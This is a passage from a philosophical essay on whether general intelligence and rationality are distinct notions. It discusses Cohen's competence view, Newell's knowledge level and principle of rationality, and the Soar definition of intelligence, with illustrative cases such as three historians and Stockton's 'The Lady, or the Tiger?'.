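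Cohen could reply that such an argument convinces her only because each step seems right to her, which is itself an intuition. That is true, but his opponents need nothing more than intuitions. If some intuitions can show that other widely shared ones are mistaken, an experiment can reveal a fault in how most people reason. Psychologists seem to agree. Smithies and colleagues can hardly think of a current research programme on reasoning in which researchers don't accept some faults in competence, although researchers in all these programmes also think people reason well much of the time.

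Even if Cohen's view were correct, intelligence and rationality would still be different things. People differ in how many kinds of problem they can solve, but on his view normal adults share one rational competence. Intelligence would have to be something else, perhaps in part how well someone's memory and attention let her use that competence.

### Newell's knowledge level

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, connected the two notions similarly, but with an ideal agent in place of a shared human competence. We can describe a computer by its voltages, its bits, or the symbols its programs manipulate. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) proposed a further level that describes only what a system knows, what its goals are and what it can do. If a friend knows where the restaurant is and has said she will meet you there, you expect her to come, though you know nothing about what her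 brain is doing.

Newell calls the law that governs the knowledge level the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. He then defines knowledge as whatever we can ascribe to an agent so that the principle predicts its behaviour. Newell recognised that this is close to Dennett's view, but he thinks the level really exists and isn't just a useful way of looking at an agent.

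An agent that followed the principle perfectly would use every consequence of what it knew. Cherniak objects that in many situations such ideals resemble phlogiston, a substance that never existed, more than the ideal gas laws, which real gases nearly obey. Newell grants that his ideal often fails. It works well for predicting that a man can find his own bedroom, but poorly for predicting what he will conclude from some new axioms in an afternoon. When it fails, Newell turns to the symbol level, which can describe how a system searches its memory and why it runs out of time.

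Some choices can't be predicted from the principle, even when the agent makes full use of its knowledge. In Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", a king makes his daughter's lover choose between two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a beautiful woman he must marry. The princess finds out which is which and signals to him to open one of them, but the story ends before we learn what is behind it. She wants him to live, but she doesn't want to lose him to a rival. Even if we knew everything she knows, we couldn't use the principle to work out which door she chose. The industrialist with circular preferences and a free Saturday is in a similar position.

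*Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird, 1989) defines a system's intelligence as how closely it approximates an agent that perfectly follows the principle. It treats generality separately, as the range of goals, knowledge and interactions with the world that a system can have. A program that knew only about noughts and crosses, and used everything it knew, would be perfectly intelligent but have almost no generality. A system has general intelligence if it closely approximates the ideal agent over a broad enough range.

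On this view, rationality is a principle rather than a property of a system, and intelligence is how closely a system follows that principle. A theory of cognition therefore needs the idea of rationality to say how intelligent a system is, just as a builder needs the idea of a vertical line to say how upright a wall is.

But we also call people more or less rational, and someone could say that Newell and his colleagues have simply defined intelligence as the degree to which a system is rational. That is fair for instrumental rationality but not for other kinds, because the principle takes goals as given and Newell doesn't require knowledge to be well founded, or even true. A man who "knows" in this sense that a potato in his sock will cure his cough, and puts one there, follows the principle fully.

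The three historians show what the definition leaves out. Assume that each wants to find out what happened to the mine.

| Historian | Ordinary diagnosis | On the definition from Rosenbloom and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Has never heard of the old calendar | Lacks knowledge | No less intelligent |
| Loses track of the letters | Lacks ability | Less intelligent |
| Makes an exception for her ancestors | Irrational | Less intelligent |

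The definition separates the first historian from the others, because Newell distinguishes lacking knowledge from failing to use it. But the second and third receive the same diagnosis under it, although they need different remedies. If the third historian's real goal was to think well of her ancestors, then she has served her goal and has no fault under the definition, which is even further from the ordinary diagnosis. The difference between the two failures matters for helping the historians, though it may not matter for designing a machine, since either failure makes the machine worse at its job.

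### Tests for counting two notions as distinct

Before treating general intelligence and rationality as two notions, a theorist could check whether they have separate definitions, whether each can occur without the other, whether they explain different things, and whether their failures have different remedies.

Defining two terms differently is easy and does little to show that they refer to different things. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have different definitions, but both refer to Venus. People usually define general intelligence as an ability and rationality by standards, so the two have separate definitions. They do not if "intelligence" and "instrumental rationality" are both just names for skill at means-end reasoning.

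Cases of one without the other are much better evidence that general intelligence and rationality are distinct, since nothing can occur without itself. The lock-keeper who knows his limits is rational without being a general problem-solver, and a general problem-solver who keeps consulting her horoscope isn't fully rational. She must still be minimally rational, because nobody can use her beliefs to solve problems without some rationality. But this dependence runs one way, since someone can be minimally rational without being a general problem-solver.

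The two notions also explain different things, though their explanations overlap. Adler's wish to save the photograph, together with ordinary good sense, explains why she ran to it, and her intelligence explains how she outwitted Holmes. Both explanations mention her beliefs and goals, so a theory can't use one notion only to study thought and the other only to study behaviour. Newell's framework shows how much of both a single principle can explain, but it isn't enough on its own when someone has the knowledge and ability to get something right and still gets it wrong.

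The fact that two problems have different remedies is weaker evidence that they are distinct than it seems, because aspirin and sleep may both cure the same headache. A theory needs a remedy that improves one thing but not the other, and ideally a second remedy that does the reverse. We have both for the historians' single mistake, since a table of dates would help the second historian much more than the third, and hiding the name of the mine would help only the third. For intelligence and rationality as general traits, we have evidence in only one direction. The training that Carey Morewedge and colleagues studied improved people's judgement, and intelligence reportedly doesn't respond to training in the same way. To test the other direction, researchers would need to make people better at solving unfamiliar problems of every kind, then check whether they still held unfounded beliefs, such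 as trust in horoscopes.
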